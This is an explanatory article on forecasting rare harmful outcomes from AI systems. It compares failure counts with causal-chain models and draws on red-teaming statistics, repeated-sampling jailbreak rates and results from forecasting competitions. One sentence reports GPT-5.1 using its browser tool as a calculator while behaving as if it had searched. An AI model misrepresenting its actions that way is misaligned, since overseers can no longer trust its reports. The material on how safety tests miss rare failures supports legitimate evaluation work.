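# Simple versus mechanistic models for forecasting rare harmful outcomes from AI systems

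## What is being forecast, and what counts as a simple or a mechanistic model

A rare harmful outcome from an AI system is one so infrequent that ordinary testing finds few or no cases. For example, a chatbot might give a user working instructions for a poison once in several hundred thousand conversations, or a driverless car might hit a pedestrian once in many millions of miles. Developers and regulators want to know these rates before a system is widely used, so that they don't have to learn them from the harm it causes.

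A simple model has few parameters (adjustable numbers) and few assumptions, and forecasters fit it directly to observed outcomes. A mechanistic model derives the forecast from a description of how the outcome comes about, such as the computation inside a neural network or the chain of events from a user's request to an injury.

Both kinds of model face the same problem of scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the probability of failure, so even a small probability can matter when use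 is heavy. In an example from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a model that handles a million queries a day and fails on one in a million produces about one harmful output a day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares systems that are right 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. Both would probably pass a 100-question test without an error, but over a million queries the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about ten.

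### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant suffered.

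If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. But the true rate may be zero or 1 in a billion, and we can't determine which from these tests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this to current AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass a test of that size with no failures 59% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 prompts to bring that figure below 5%. If the model fails once in 100,000 prompts, even a test of 10,000 prompts would find no failures nine times in ten. Kaur also calculated how much a clean result should change the view of someone who is undecided between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. After 520 prompts with no failures,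 the odds on the higher rate fall only from even to 0.77 to 1.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, and test prompts often are not. Test writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse others from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation within a template. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. As a rough approximation, 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to more than 3 in 1,000.

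The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be more like real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks for comparison. Without some assumption that links the test to real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The bound also depends on how reliably failures are detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for events when they report none. If an automated grader misses half of all harmful answers, the true bound is twice the calculated one.

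Estimates of rare failure rates improve slowly with more testing. To estimate a rate to within about 10%, a tester needs to see roughly 100 failures, which takes about ten million trials if the rate is 1 in 100,000. Forecasting failures too rare for the test to measure therefore requires more than the raw count, such as an assumption about the shape of the tail (the extreme end of a distribution, where the rare cases lie) or some knowledge of how the failure happens.

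### Number of parameters and presence of a mechanism

"Simple" and "mechanistic" describe different properties of a model. Simplicity depends on how many parameters the model has, and a model is mechanistic if it describes a mechanism, so both mechanistic and non-mechanistic models can have few parameters or many. The statistician Leo Breiman divided data analysts into those who use simple, interpretable models and those who use flexible algorithms such as neural networks. *Breiman's two cultures* (Miller, Foti and Fox, 2021) adds a third category, mechanistic models, which encode scientific knowledge about what generates the data.

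The simplest model with few parameters and no mechanism is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. Jones and colleagues use a slightly more complex model, which also doesn't represent why an AI system misbehaves. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score. They then fit the two parameters of a straight line, its slope and intercept, to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to much larger numbers of queries.

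A short formula can also describe a mechanism. The SEIR equations of epidemiology divide a population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed people, and a few rates set how quickly people move from one group to the next. Because each rate describes a real process, an epidemiologist who thinks that closing schools would cut contacts by a fifth can change the transmission rate to match and forecast the effect, even if no school has closed yet.

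Some very large forecasting studies assume no theory of how failures arise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the replies that an automated grader marked as misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations. The method is on the border between simple and mechanistic because it runs the neural network that would cause the harm. But nobody has to describe how the network works or fit its parameters to the failures, and the forecast is still a count.

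The remaining combination is the long causal chain. To forecast how often a chatbot contributes to a poisoning, an analyst might estimate how many people seek such help, how often they get past the model's refusals, how often the instructions are correct, how many people can then obtain the ingredients, and how many go undetected. The analyst needs a separate number for each link, and most of those numbers depend on the earlier links. Simulators of insulin, glucose and carbohydrates in diabetes research are similarly elaborate.

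Real models often mix these types. Miller and colleagues found a glucose simulator too rigid to fit readings from patients' daily lives, so they kept its equations and let a statistical model vary its settings over time. Whether such added detail improves a forecast depends on the balance between bias (error from wrong assumptions) and variance (error from having little data).

### What a fair test of a forecast needs

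Almost any model can be adjusted until it matches the outcomes used to build it. A fair test is therefore out of sample, meaning that it uses outcomes that played no part in building or fitting the model. Jones and colleagues divided a large pool of machine-written queries into separate sets, fitted their line on a small set and checked it on a much larger one. Both sets came from the same source, so the check tests whether the forecasts hold as the number of queries grows, but not whether they hold under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and use. Williams and colleagues attempted a harder task, forecasting 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and comparing the forecasts with the model's behaviour among real users. They revised the forecasts after the release, but froze them before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

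The test also needs a baseline, a plain forecast that a better method has to beat. If failure rates seldom change by more than half from one release to the next, copying the last model's rate (the previous-rate baseline) will usually be more accurate than a forecast that is only within a factor of two of the truth. Jones and colleagues used a different baseline, a bell curve fitted to all of the scores, to test whether focusing on the highest scores improved the forecasts.

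Subtracting the forecast rate from the actual rate is a poor way to score forecasts of small probabilities. For one kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. The difference is only about 0.03 percentage points, even though the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Multiplicative error, the larger rate divided by the smaller, is therefore a better measure. Log error is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, about 1.3 in this case. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 for something that happens once in a million has a log error of 2.

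A ratio can't be used as an error measure when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half a failure to every count and one to the number of trials, which turns zero in 100,000 into about 0.5 in 100,000. The ratio also doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. Jones and colleagues therefore report separately how often their forecasts were too low, because underestimates give developers a false sense of security.

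Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the forecasts imply. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 product releases a 1% chance of a serious incident, about ten of them should have one. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Suppose two kinds of failure occur at rates of 2 and 18 per 100,000 replies. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 for each gets the total right but is five times too high for the rarer kind.

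A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Plain distance between forecast and outcome fails this condition. Take someone who believes that an incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and score the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of about 0.002, while a forecast of zero has an expected penalty of 0.001, so the rule rewards the answer "never". A logarithmic score removes that incentive, because the penalty for an event that the forecaster called impossible is infinite. For K failures in N trials and a forecast rate p, the penalty is

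−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)].

Williams and colleagues chose this score for their formal tests. If there are 10 failures in 100,000 trials, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 has a penalty of 102.1, a forecast of 1 per 100,000 has a penalty of 116.1, and a forecast of 100 per 100,000 has a penalty of 169.1. A tenfold overestimate therefore raises the penalty much more than a tenfold underestimate, the reverse of what most people concerned with safety would want. The same tenfold error also adds about ten times as much to the penalty when the failure is ten times as common, so the average score can be good despite a large error on the rarest category. It is sensible to publish multiplicative errors alongside the score, as Williams and colleagues do.

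### Three different targets

The easiest target to forecast is the rate of a known failure, because the forecaster has a name for it, a way to recognise it and usually some past counts. The forecast still depends on how the failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected incidents under three definitions: harmful answers only, those plus every failure to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish.

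An average reveals little about the worst case among many uses. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer once in 100,000 queries. One does so at random, while the other always does so for one particular query in 100,000 and never for the rest, so anyone who finds that query can repeat the harm at will. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Where a single occurrence would be a disaster, they forecast the chance of at least one, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all the queries. For a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, that chance is about 63%.

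Testing each query once can badly understate this kind of risk. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and found that 1.6% of them produced a harmful answer when each was tried once, while 74% produced at least one when each was tried 10,000 times. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose, is good at finding such cases, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it does not measure their probability. Testers pick prompts because they work, so the success rate among those prompts is no guide to the rate among ordinary ones.

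Failures of a kind nobody has seen before are the hardest to forecast. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and developers had no earlier counts of this to work from. In such cases, a forecaster can offer an upper limit on the rate. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more, or roughly 1 in 35,000 replies. That was the lowest rate they could expect to detect in some 700,000 sampled replies, assuming their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times. The rule of three would give a much lower limit, about 1 in 230,000, but it assumes that someone would recognise a single case. At 100 million uses a day, a failure just under the 0.003% threshold would still happen nearly 3,000 times.

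Forecasting is even harder before release. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. If the failure depends on a new feature that was unavailable in the old conversations, replaying more of them may never reveal it.

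## Why added detail can help or hurt a forecast of rare events

Adding detail to a forecasting model can correct a wrong assumption, but the forecaster then has more quantities to estimate, and each estimate has its own error. Statisticians describe this trade-off with the bias-variance decomposition. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives it for squared error, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome:

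expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

A model fitted many times, each time to a fresh sample of data, will give different forecasts. Bias is the difference between the average of those forecasts and the true value. Variance is how widely the forecasts scatter around that average. Noise is the randomness that remains even if the forecaster knows the true process exactly. For example, if a chatbot fails at random twice a month on average, a forecast of two failures will be wrong in about three months out of four.

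For rare events, it is more useful to apply the decomposition to log error.

### How a wrong model can be more accurate than a correct one

Suppose an outcome depends on two factors, and an analyst fits the effects of both. The model has the correct form and therefore no bias, but with little data the estimated effects may be far off. Leaving out the second factor adds bias and removes some variance. Shmueli gives the condition under which leaving out q factors lowers the expected error of a linear model:

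qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂.

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, β₂ holds the true effects of the omitted factors, and X₂ holds their values in the data. The matrix I − H₁ removes the part of X₂ that the remaining factors already account for. With a single omitted factor, the condition means that the smaller model forecasts better if the omitted effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. This is more likely when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the effect is weak or the factors are correlated.

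Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated series in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous random shock. They forecast the next value with a model of the correct form and with a simpler one that ignores the previous shock. With 50 or 100 past values, the simpler model was more accurate in a sizeable share of the settings they tried, although that share shrank as the series grew longer. Having few parameters did not guarantee accuracy, since a third model, which also had a single coefficient but used only the previous shock, forecast comparatively poorly.

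*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains that with enough data, the more complex model eventually performs better, because its variance falls while the simple model's bias remains. The trade-off between bias and variance is not universal. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) examines forecasts that average the k most similar past cases, where a smaller k makes the model more flexible. On new cases, for k from 1 to 10, models with lower bias also had lower variance, so choosing among them involved no trade-off.

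In these examples, the detailed model has the higher variance because the analyst fits all its parameters to the same outcomes. For rare failures, the simple model often has the higher variance. A count of failures has little bias if the test resembles real use, but its variance is high because the test produces only a handful of failures. A causal chain with numbers taken from other sources does not depend on those few failures, but it is biased if any of its numbers is wrong.

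*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar choice, between making a decision directly from observed data and fitting a probability model first. Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. If the error in the model's form is much smaller than this noise, fitting the model first gives better decisions. If the error is much larger, using the data directly is better, and if the two are about equal, which method is better depends on the case. Some errors in the model's form do almost no harm, such as those that a small change in the parameters can correct for.

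### Counting failures versus multiplying six steps

Counts of rare, independent failures approximately follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. An estimate based on k failures therefore has a relative error of about 1/√k. Souleyrette, Haas and Maze point out in *Validation and implication of segmentation on Empirical Bayes for highway safety studies* that small counts give crude estimates.

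| Failures observed | Relative error | Approximate error as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 58% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 32% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |

Suppose a forecaster multiplies six probabilities, each with about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2 of the truth. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. If the six errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms also add, so the typical error of the product is a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. If all six estimates are off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, notes that a desk calculator is enough for such an analysis when the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

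Forecasters can also overstate uncertainty by combining all the pessimistic values. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* gives an example with three independent quantities, each with a 95th percentile 100 times its 5th percentile. The 95th percentile of their product is about 2,900 times its 5th percentile, whereas multiplying the three ratios would suggest a million times.

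With three failures, the count is much more accurate than the chain. With ten, each link would have to be accurate to about 14% for the chain to match the count. With one failure, the two are about equally accurate, because a range with two-in-three coverage for the count runs from about 0.17 to 3.3 times the observed rate. The table's approximation is poor for so small a count. With no failures, the count gives only an upper limit (by the rule of three), while the chain still gives an estimate.

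If the failure rate is one in a million, observing three failures takes about three million trials. A chain can need far fewer if testers can measure each link separately. Suppose there are six links, each with a probability of 1 in 10. A hundred trials of each link, or 600 in total, would produce about ten successes per link, and the product would have a relative error of about 73%. Counting complete failures would take about 1.9 million trials to reach the same accuracy. But testers have to measure each link under the conditions that the earlier links create. For example, they need the share of correct instructions among answers that got past the model's refusals, which may differ from the share among ordinary answers.

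Experiments on human judgment also suggest that multiplying component estimates helps most when the total is very uncertain. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying. Multiplying reduced the typical error for the yearly number of US car accidents from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. For yearly immigration from Argentina, it raised the error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. In that case, people were as unsure of the components as of the total, and their errors were not independent. Multiplying helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or above and hurt with three of the four smaller ones.

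None of those quantities was a probability, so the results may not carry over to rare failures. A forum review, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, found only weak evidence for or against forecasting yes-or-no events by multiplying the probabilities of individual steps.

### Wrong forms and missing pathways

A model is misspecified if no choice of parameters would make it correct. Such a model can fit ordinary cases well and still be badly wrong in the tail. Suppose a forecaster fits a bell curve to scores for how harmful a chatbot's answers are, but the scores really follow a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. If the two have the same mean and standard deviation, the bell curve puts 2.3% of answers more than two standard deviations above the mean, while the true figure is 2.6%. A test with several hundred answers could not reliably detect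 that difference. Beyond five standard deviations, the bell curve gives about 1 in 3.5 million, while the true figure is about 1 in 8,700, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 400. One response is to use extreme value theory, which describes the shapes that tails can take.

Mechanistic models can have the wrong form too. *Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for networks of biological populations* (Li, Ionides and colleagues, 2023) re-examined an influential model of how COVID-19 spread among 373 Chinese cities in early 2020. The travel data showed nobody arriving in some small cities, so the virus could not reach them in the model, which gave the observed outbreak a probability of zero. After Li and colleagues added the missing travel, the model still fitted the case counts much worse than two statistical formulas that did not represent transmission. When they also let the transmission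 rate vary at random, the model fitted better than both formulas. It had 15 fitted parameters, while the formulas had more than 370, mostly because they described each city separately. These comparisons measured fit to the same data and did not test out-of-sample forecasts.

The missing travel is an example of an omitted pathway. The probabilities of separate pathways to a harm add up, so omitting one makes the forecast too low. Omitting a pathway that contributes 1 in a million hardly matters if the modelled pathways contribute 1 in 100, but it makes the forecast about 1,000 times too low if they contribute 1 in a billion. A count includes every pathway that the test allows, even those nobody has thought of.

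The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats omitted pathways as a separate kind of uncertainty in its guidance on risk models for power plants. Analysts omit some pathways because they have no method for modelling them, some because they believe the contribution to risk is negligible, and some because nobody has recognised them. The NRC accepts a deliberately pessimistic estimate for known omissions. Analysis cannot cover unrecognised pathways, so the NRC relies on safety margins, layers of protection and monitoring for those.

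Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, extend this reasoning to any flaw in the argument behind a forecast. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. The same correction would barely change a forecast of 10%. Ord and colleagues consider an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation reasonable, based partly on dosing mistakes in hospitals. At that rate, a model with 100 such calculations has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake.

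Chains can also give wrong forecasts because their links are not independent. Two safeguards that each miss 1 harmful answer in 1,000 will both miss 1 in a million if they fail independently, but 1 in 1,000 if they always miss the same answers. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) calculated the failure probability of a pressure tank under different assumptions about dependence and found that these assumptions strongly affected the result. The estimates for different links can also share errors, for example when analysts base several of them on one dataset.

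### When the system, its users or its safeguards change

A model fitted to past outcomes gives no basis for forecasting once conditions change how those outcomes arise. If a developer retrains a chatbot, opens it to new users or adds a filter, the old failure rate may no longer apply. Forecasters who have the mechanism right can tell which part of the forecast to change. They would halve the forecast if a new filter blocked half of the harmful answers that used to reach users, and triple it if three times as many users tried to get past the refusals. To update the simple model, they would have to wait for new failures, which the developer may want to avoid.

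To forecast the effect of a change, a modeller needs a model of the right form and a good estimate of how much each link will change. In the COVID-19 study, Li and colleagues estimated that before the lockdown of January 2020, each infected person would infect 3.5 others in a population with no immunity, and that the lockdown and related measures cut this to 0.7. A curve fitted only to earlier case counts would not have anticipated this fivefold reduction. But they estimated the new transmission rate from cases reported after the lockdown, so their model measured the effect rather than forecasting it. In the earlier analysis, which used much the same mechanism, the estimated reduction was only 2.4-fold.

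After a small change to the system, the previous-rate baseline may still be more accurate than a mechanistic model. If the old system had ten failures and the failure rate typically changes by a factor of 1.5 between versions, the baseline is typically off by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 5.5 for the six-step chain.

Forecasters can also model only the link that changed, multiplying the old system's observed failure rate by the estimated change in that link. Errors in the other five links then cancel, if those links stay the same. If the old system had 30 failures and the estimated change is uncertain by a factor of 2, the forecast is typically off by a factor of about 2. The method fails if other links respond to the change, for example if attackers find a way around the new filter.

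### Combining mechanisms with counts

Another way to combine evidence is shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards a base rate from comparable cases. It accepts some bias in return for less variance. A standard formula, also used in road safety, is

estimate = wμ + (1 − w)y, where w = 1/(1 + μ/φ).

Here y is the number of failures in the test, μ is the number expected from comparable systems, and φ is larger when those systems are more alike. If μ and φ are both 2 and the test finds six failures, w is 0.5 and the estimate is four. If μ is only 0.1 and φ is still 2, w rises to 0.95, so the estimate stays close to 0.1 if the test finds no failures.

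A mechanistic forecast can replace the base rate in this formula as the Bayesian prior, the forecaster's belief before seeing the test results. The shape of the prior matters when the forecast is badly wrong. Suppose a chain gives a rate of 1 in 100,000, and a test then finds three failures in 20,000 trials, or about 1 in 6,700. With φ set to 1, the formula gives 1 in 30,000 because it implies a gamma prior in which rates far above the forecast are almost impossible. A lognormal prior that reflects the chain's 5.5-fold uncertainty gives about 1 in 9,000, much closer to the observed rate.

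Forecasters can also average the outputs of separate models. The ordinary average of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 2,000, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average makes sense if one of the models is right and nobody knows which, as in the formula from Ord and colleagues. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are noisy estimates of the same rate. If two such estimates are each typically off by a factor of 4, and their errors are independent, their geometric mean is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. Averaging reduces the error less if both estimates depend on the same test or the same mistaken assumption.

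According to the NRC, analysts of nuclear risk usually choose one model and seldom assign weights to alternatives. The NRC's guidance is to check whether a credible alternative would significantly change the assessment.

### Predictions to test against outcomes

The theory leads to several predictions about forecasts of rare failures:

- When a test yields three or more failures and conditions stay the same, simple models should have smaller log errors than long causal chains. When a test is too small to yield even one failure on average, chains should be more accurate than raw counts. A base rate may still be more accurate than either if comparable systems differ from one another by less than the chain's typical error.
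- Complex models fitted to outcomes should improve relative to simple ones as data accumulate. A chain with fixed numbers should fall behind.
- Curves fitted to the tail should become less accurate the further forecasters extend them beyond the data.
- Chains that omit pathways should produce more underestimates than overestimates, and the underestimates should be worst for the lowest forecasts.
- After a large change, mechanistic models should be more accurate than the previous rate if developers have measured the links that changed. They should also forecast the ratio of the new rate to the old one better than the new rate itself.
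- Combined forecasts should usually be more accurate than the forecasts that go into them, unless those share a source of error.

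## How simple and complex forecasts have fared in other fields

Researchers in business, epidemiology and ecology have spent decades comparing simple forecasts with complex ones, and their results are relevant to several of these predictions. Most of the comparisons concern quantities that are easy to count, such as monthly sales or weekly flu cases, but a few concern rare catastrophes, such as reactor meltdowns and the loss of a Space Shuttle.

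### Green and Armstrong's review

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, gathered 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that allowed a numerical comparison, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. The difference was similar for every type of forecast.

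| Type of forecast | Comparisons | Simple method better or similar | Extra error of complex methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |
| Extrapolation from past values | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Causal models | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combinations of forecasts | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |

Green and Armstrong count a method as simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand and explain it, regardless of how many variables it has or how much work it took to build. By this definition, averaging several forecasts and breaking a problem into parts are simple, but Bayesian methods are complex. A six-step causal chain would probably count as simple, and a two-parameter curve fitted to the tail might count as complex if the managers who rely on it could not explain it. The 27% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much adding parameters or a mechanism worsens forecasts.

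Some studies in the review are closer to that question. In one, researchers forecast the audience shares of 12 televised sporting events from data on 34 earlier programmes. A regression with one variable had errors 37% smaller than those of two regressions with more variables, as one would expect from the bias-variance argument with so small a sample. In another, Andreas Graefe took all 27 variables from nine established models of US presidential elections and gave them equal weights, which left hardly any parameters to fit. The errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical original model and 29% smaller than those of the best one.

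Green and Armstrong chose and classified studies in a way that could have introduced bias. They searched the internet and reference lists, wrote to researchers, and looked especially for studies in which complexity had helped. But they decided themselves which methods were complex. When they circulated a draft and asked for contrary evidence, they added few of the suggested studies, mostly because complexity in those studies meant the number of variables. Researchers who had written a paper on neural networks disagreed with how the review interpreted their results. Green and Armstrong call their assessment crude and do not claim to have found every relevant study.

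The main published objection concerns a companion paper, in which Armstrong, Green and Graefe proposed a "Golden Rule" of forecasting: be conservative. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accept the rule for the average situation but give two counterexamples. In the first, they reanalysed 998 monthly series from an earlier forecasting competition and tested forecasts against later observations in each series. ARIMA models were about 35% more accurate than simpler methods, such as exponential smoothing, on series where the ranking of methods had stayed much the same over time. ARIMA models forecast from a series' past values and past errors, while exponential smoothing uses a weighted average that gives recent values the most weight. Over all the series, however, the most accurate method was a fairly simple one, exponential smoothing with a trend that gradually levels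 off.

The second counterexample was the price of gasoline. With 60 or 108 months of data, a regression that estimated a separate weight for each of four predictors was more accurate overall than one with equal weights. With 24 months, equal weights were slightly better for forecasts up to six months ahead and about 6% worse beyond that. This fits the prediction that models with more fitted parameters become more useful as data accumulate. Fildes and Petropoulos conclude that forecasters should choose a method by looking at the data they have.

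### The M competitions

Since 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised the M competitions, a series of contests that test many forecasting methods on the same data. Green and Armstrong calculated that simple methods had errors 34% smaller than complex ones in the first contest, 27% smaller in the second and only about 1% smaller in the third. They suggest that contestants had by then learned from the earlier results and entered fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly.

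In the fourth contest, M4, contestants forecast 100,000 time series. According to University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined mostly statistical forecasts. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, merged a statistical model with machine learning and was nearly 10% more accurate than a benchmark that averaged standard methods. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat that benchmark, and only one beat a forecast that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season.

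Machine learning did much better in the fifth contest, M5, held in 2020. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams forecast four weeks of Walmart's daily sales, from single products in single stores up to the company's total for three states. The winner's errors were 22.4% smaller than those of the best benchmark, exponential smoothing.

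Much of the difference comes from the data. Series in the earlier contests were mostly unrelated, and contestants saw only their past values. The 42,840 series in M5 were closely related, so a model could use data on one product to help forecast another. Contestants also had data on prices, promotions and special events, and more than five years of daily figures for each series.

Even with all these data, complex methods often failed to beat simple ones. Only 7.5% of teams beat exponential smoothing, and more than half did no better than a forecast that repeats the last value. Some may have lost interest early. But another 257 teams produced a forecast that would have beaten exponential smoothing and submitted a different one. The organisers think this was probably because the teams' own tests misled them. A developer who picks the best of several complex models by testing them on past failures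 runs the same risk.

The results for individual products are the most relevant to rare events, because many products sell nothing on most days. The top 50 teams improved on exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for total sales but only 3% for individual products. Even a good model has less room to improve at the product level, because much of the error is noise when sales are mostly zeros.

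*Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) found that the winner beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. Kolassa also tested very simple methods on the companion contest, in which teams forecast the range of possible sales. For single products in single stores, reading the range directly from past sales was competitive with the top 50 entries and did better than fitting standard formulas for count data, although an ARIMA benchmark appeared to be better still. Kolassa suspects that Walmart's sales were unusually easy to forecast with simple methods because the company runs few promotions, so its sales change less abruptly than those of most retailers.

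### Mechanistic and statistical models of epidemics

In epidemiology, researchers have compared mechanistic models with statistical ones, which rely only on patterns in past case counts. These comparisons test the value of including a mechanism more directly than they test the value of simplicity.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run flu forecasting challenges since 2013. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* compared 14 models with a baseline that used the average of past seasons. Nine models beat the baseline at forecasting national flu levels one week ahead, but only three did so four weeks ahead, and only one beat it at forecasting when the season would start.

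For the next season, *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* (Kandula, Yamana and colleagues, 2018) compared weekly forecasts from a mechanistic model, two statistical methods that matched the current season to past ones, and a combination of eight models of both kinds. The combination was the most accurate overall. During the season, some regional outbreaks were so large that the mechanistic model's simulated population ran short of people who could still catch flu, and the researchers had to add more by hand.

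*Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* reports that a weighted combination of 21 models did better on average in 2017–18 than any of its members. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* lists mechanistic and statistical models among both the best and the worst performers, so it is hard to predict a model's accuracy from its type.

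Mechanistic models did worse with dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease. In *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (2019), Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues asked 16 teams to forecast the size and timing of eight seasonal epidemics in a Peruvian city and a Puerto Rican one. The teams finalised their models before they received data for the last four seasons. Each forecast's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

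Models with a mechanistic part scored 0.65 lower than purely statistical ones after adjusting for the season, the city and the week of the forecast, so they typically gave the actual outcome about half as much probability. Teams that combined several models scored 1.02 higher than those that did not, or nearly three times as much probability. Both differences come from a small number of teams, which may have differed in skill as well as in method.

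The mechanistic models probably scored poorly partly because all but one simulated the mosquito population, and nobody had mosquito counts to check the simulations against. A causal model of chatbot poisonings would have a similar problem, since developers can rarely measure how many people seek such help. Large epidemics were the hardest to forecast for all kinds of model. The average score fell by 0.43 for each standard deviation increase in the height of the peak.

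Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, compared two mechanistic models with three statistical ones in six US states during the first year of the pandemic. The mechanistic models use the renewal equation:

expected new infections on day t = Rₜ × Σⱼ wⱼ Iₜ₋ⱼ.

Here Iₜ₋ⱼ is the number of people infected j days earlier, wⱼ is the share of transmission that happens j days after infection, and Rₜ is the average number of people each case infects. Each week, the researchers fitted all five models to the previous two months of data and forecast the next two weeks. They measured the forecasts' multiplicative error.

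The most accurate model on average was a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method for fitting curves. The least accurate was a statistical program called Prophet, and the mechanistic models came in between. But Prophet was the best of the five at predicting sharp rises (weekly increases of at least 25%), which matter most to hospitals. The other two statistical models also predicted these rises better than the mechanistic models did.

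Banholzer and colleagues made these forecasts after the event, with corrected case counts, and all five models assumed that recent trends would continue. They did not test whether a mechanistic model can forecast the effect of a lockdown or a vaccine, which is where knowing the mechanism should help most.

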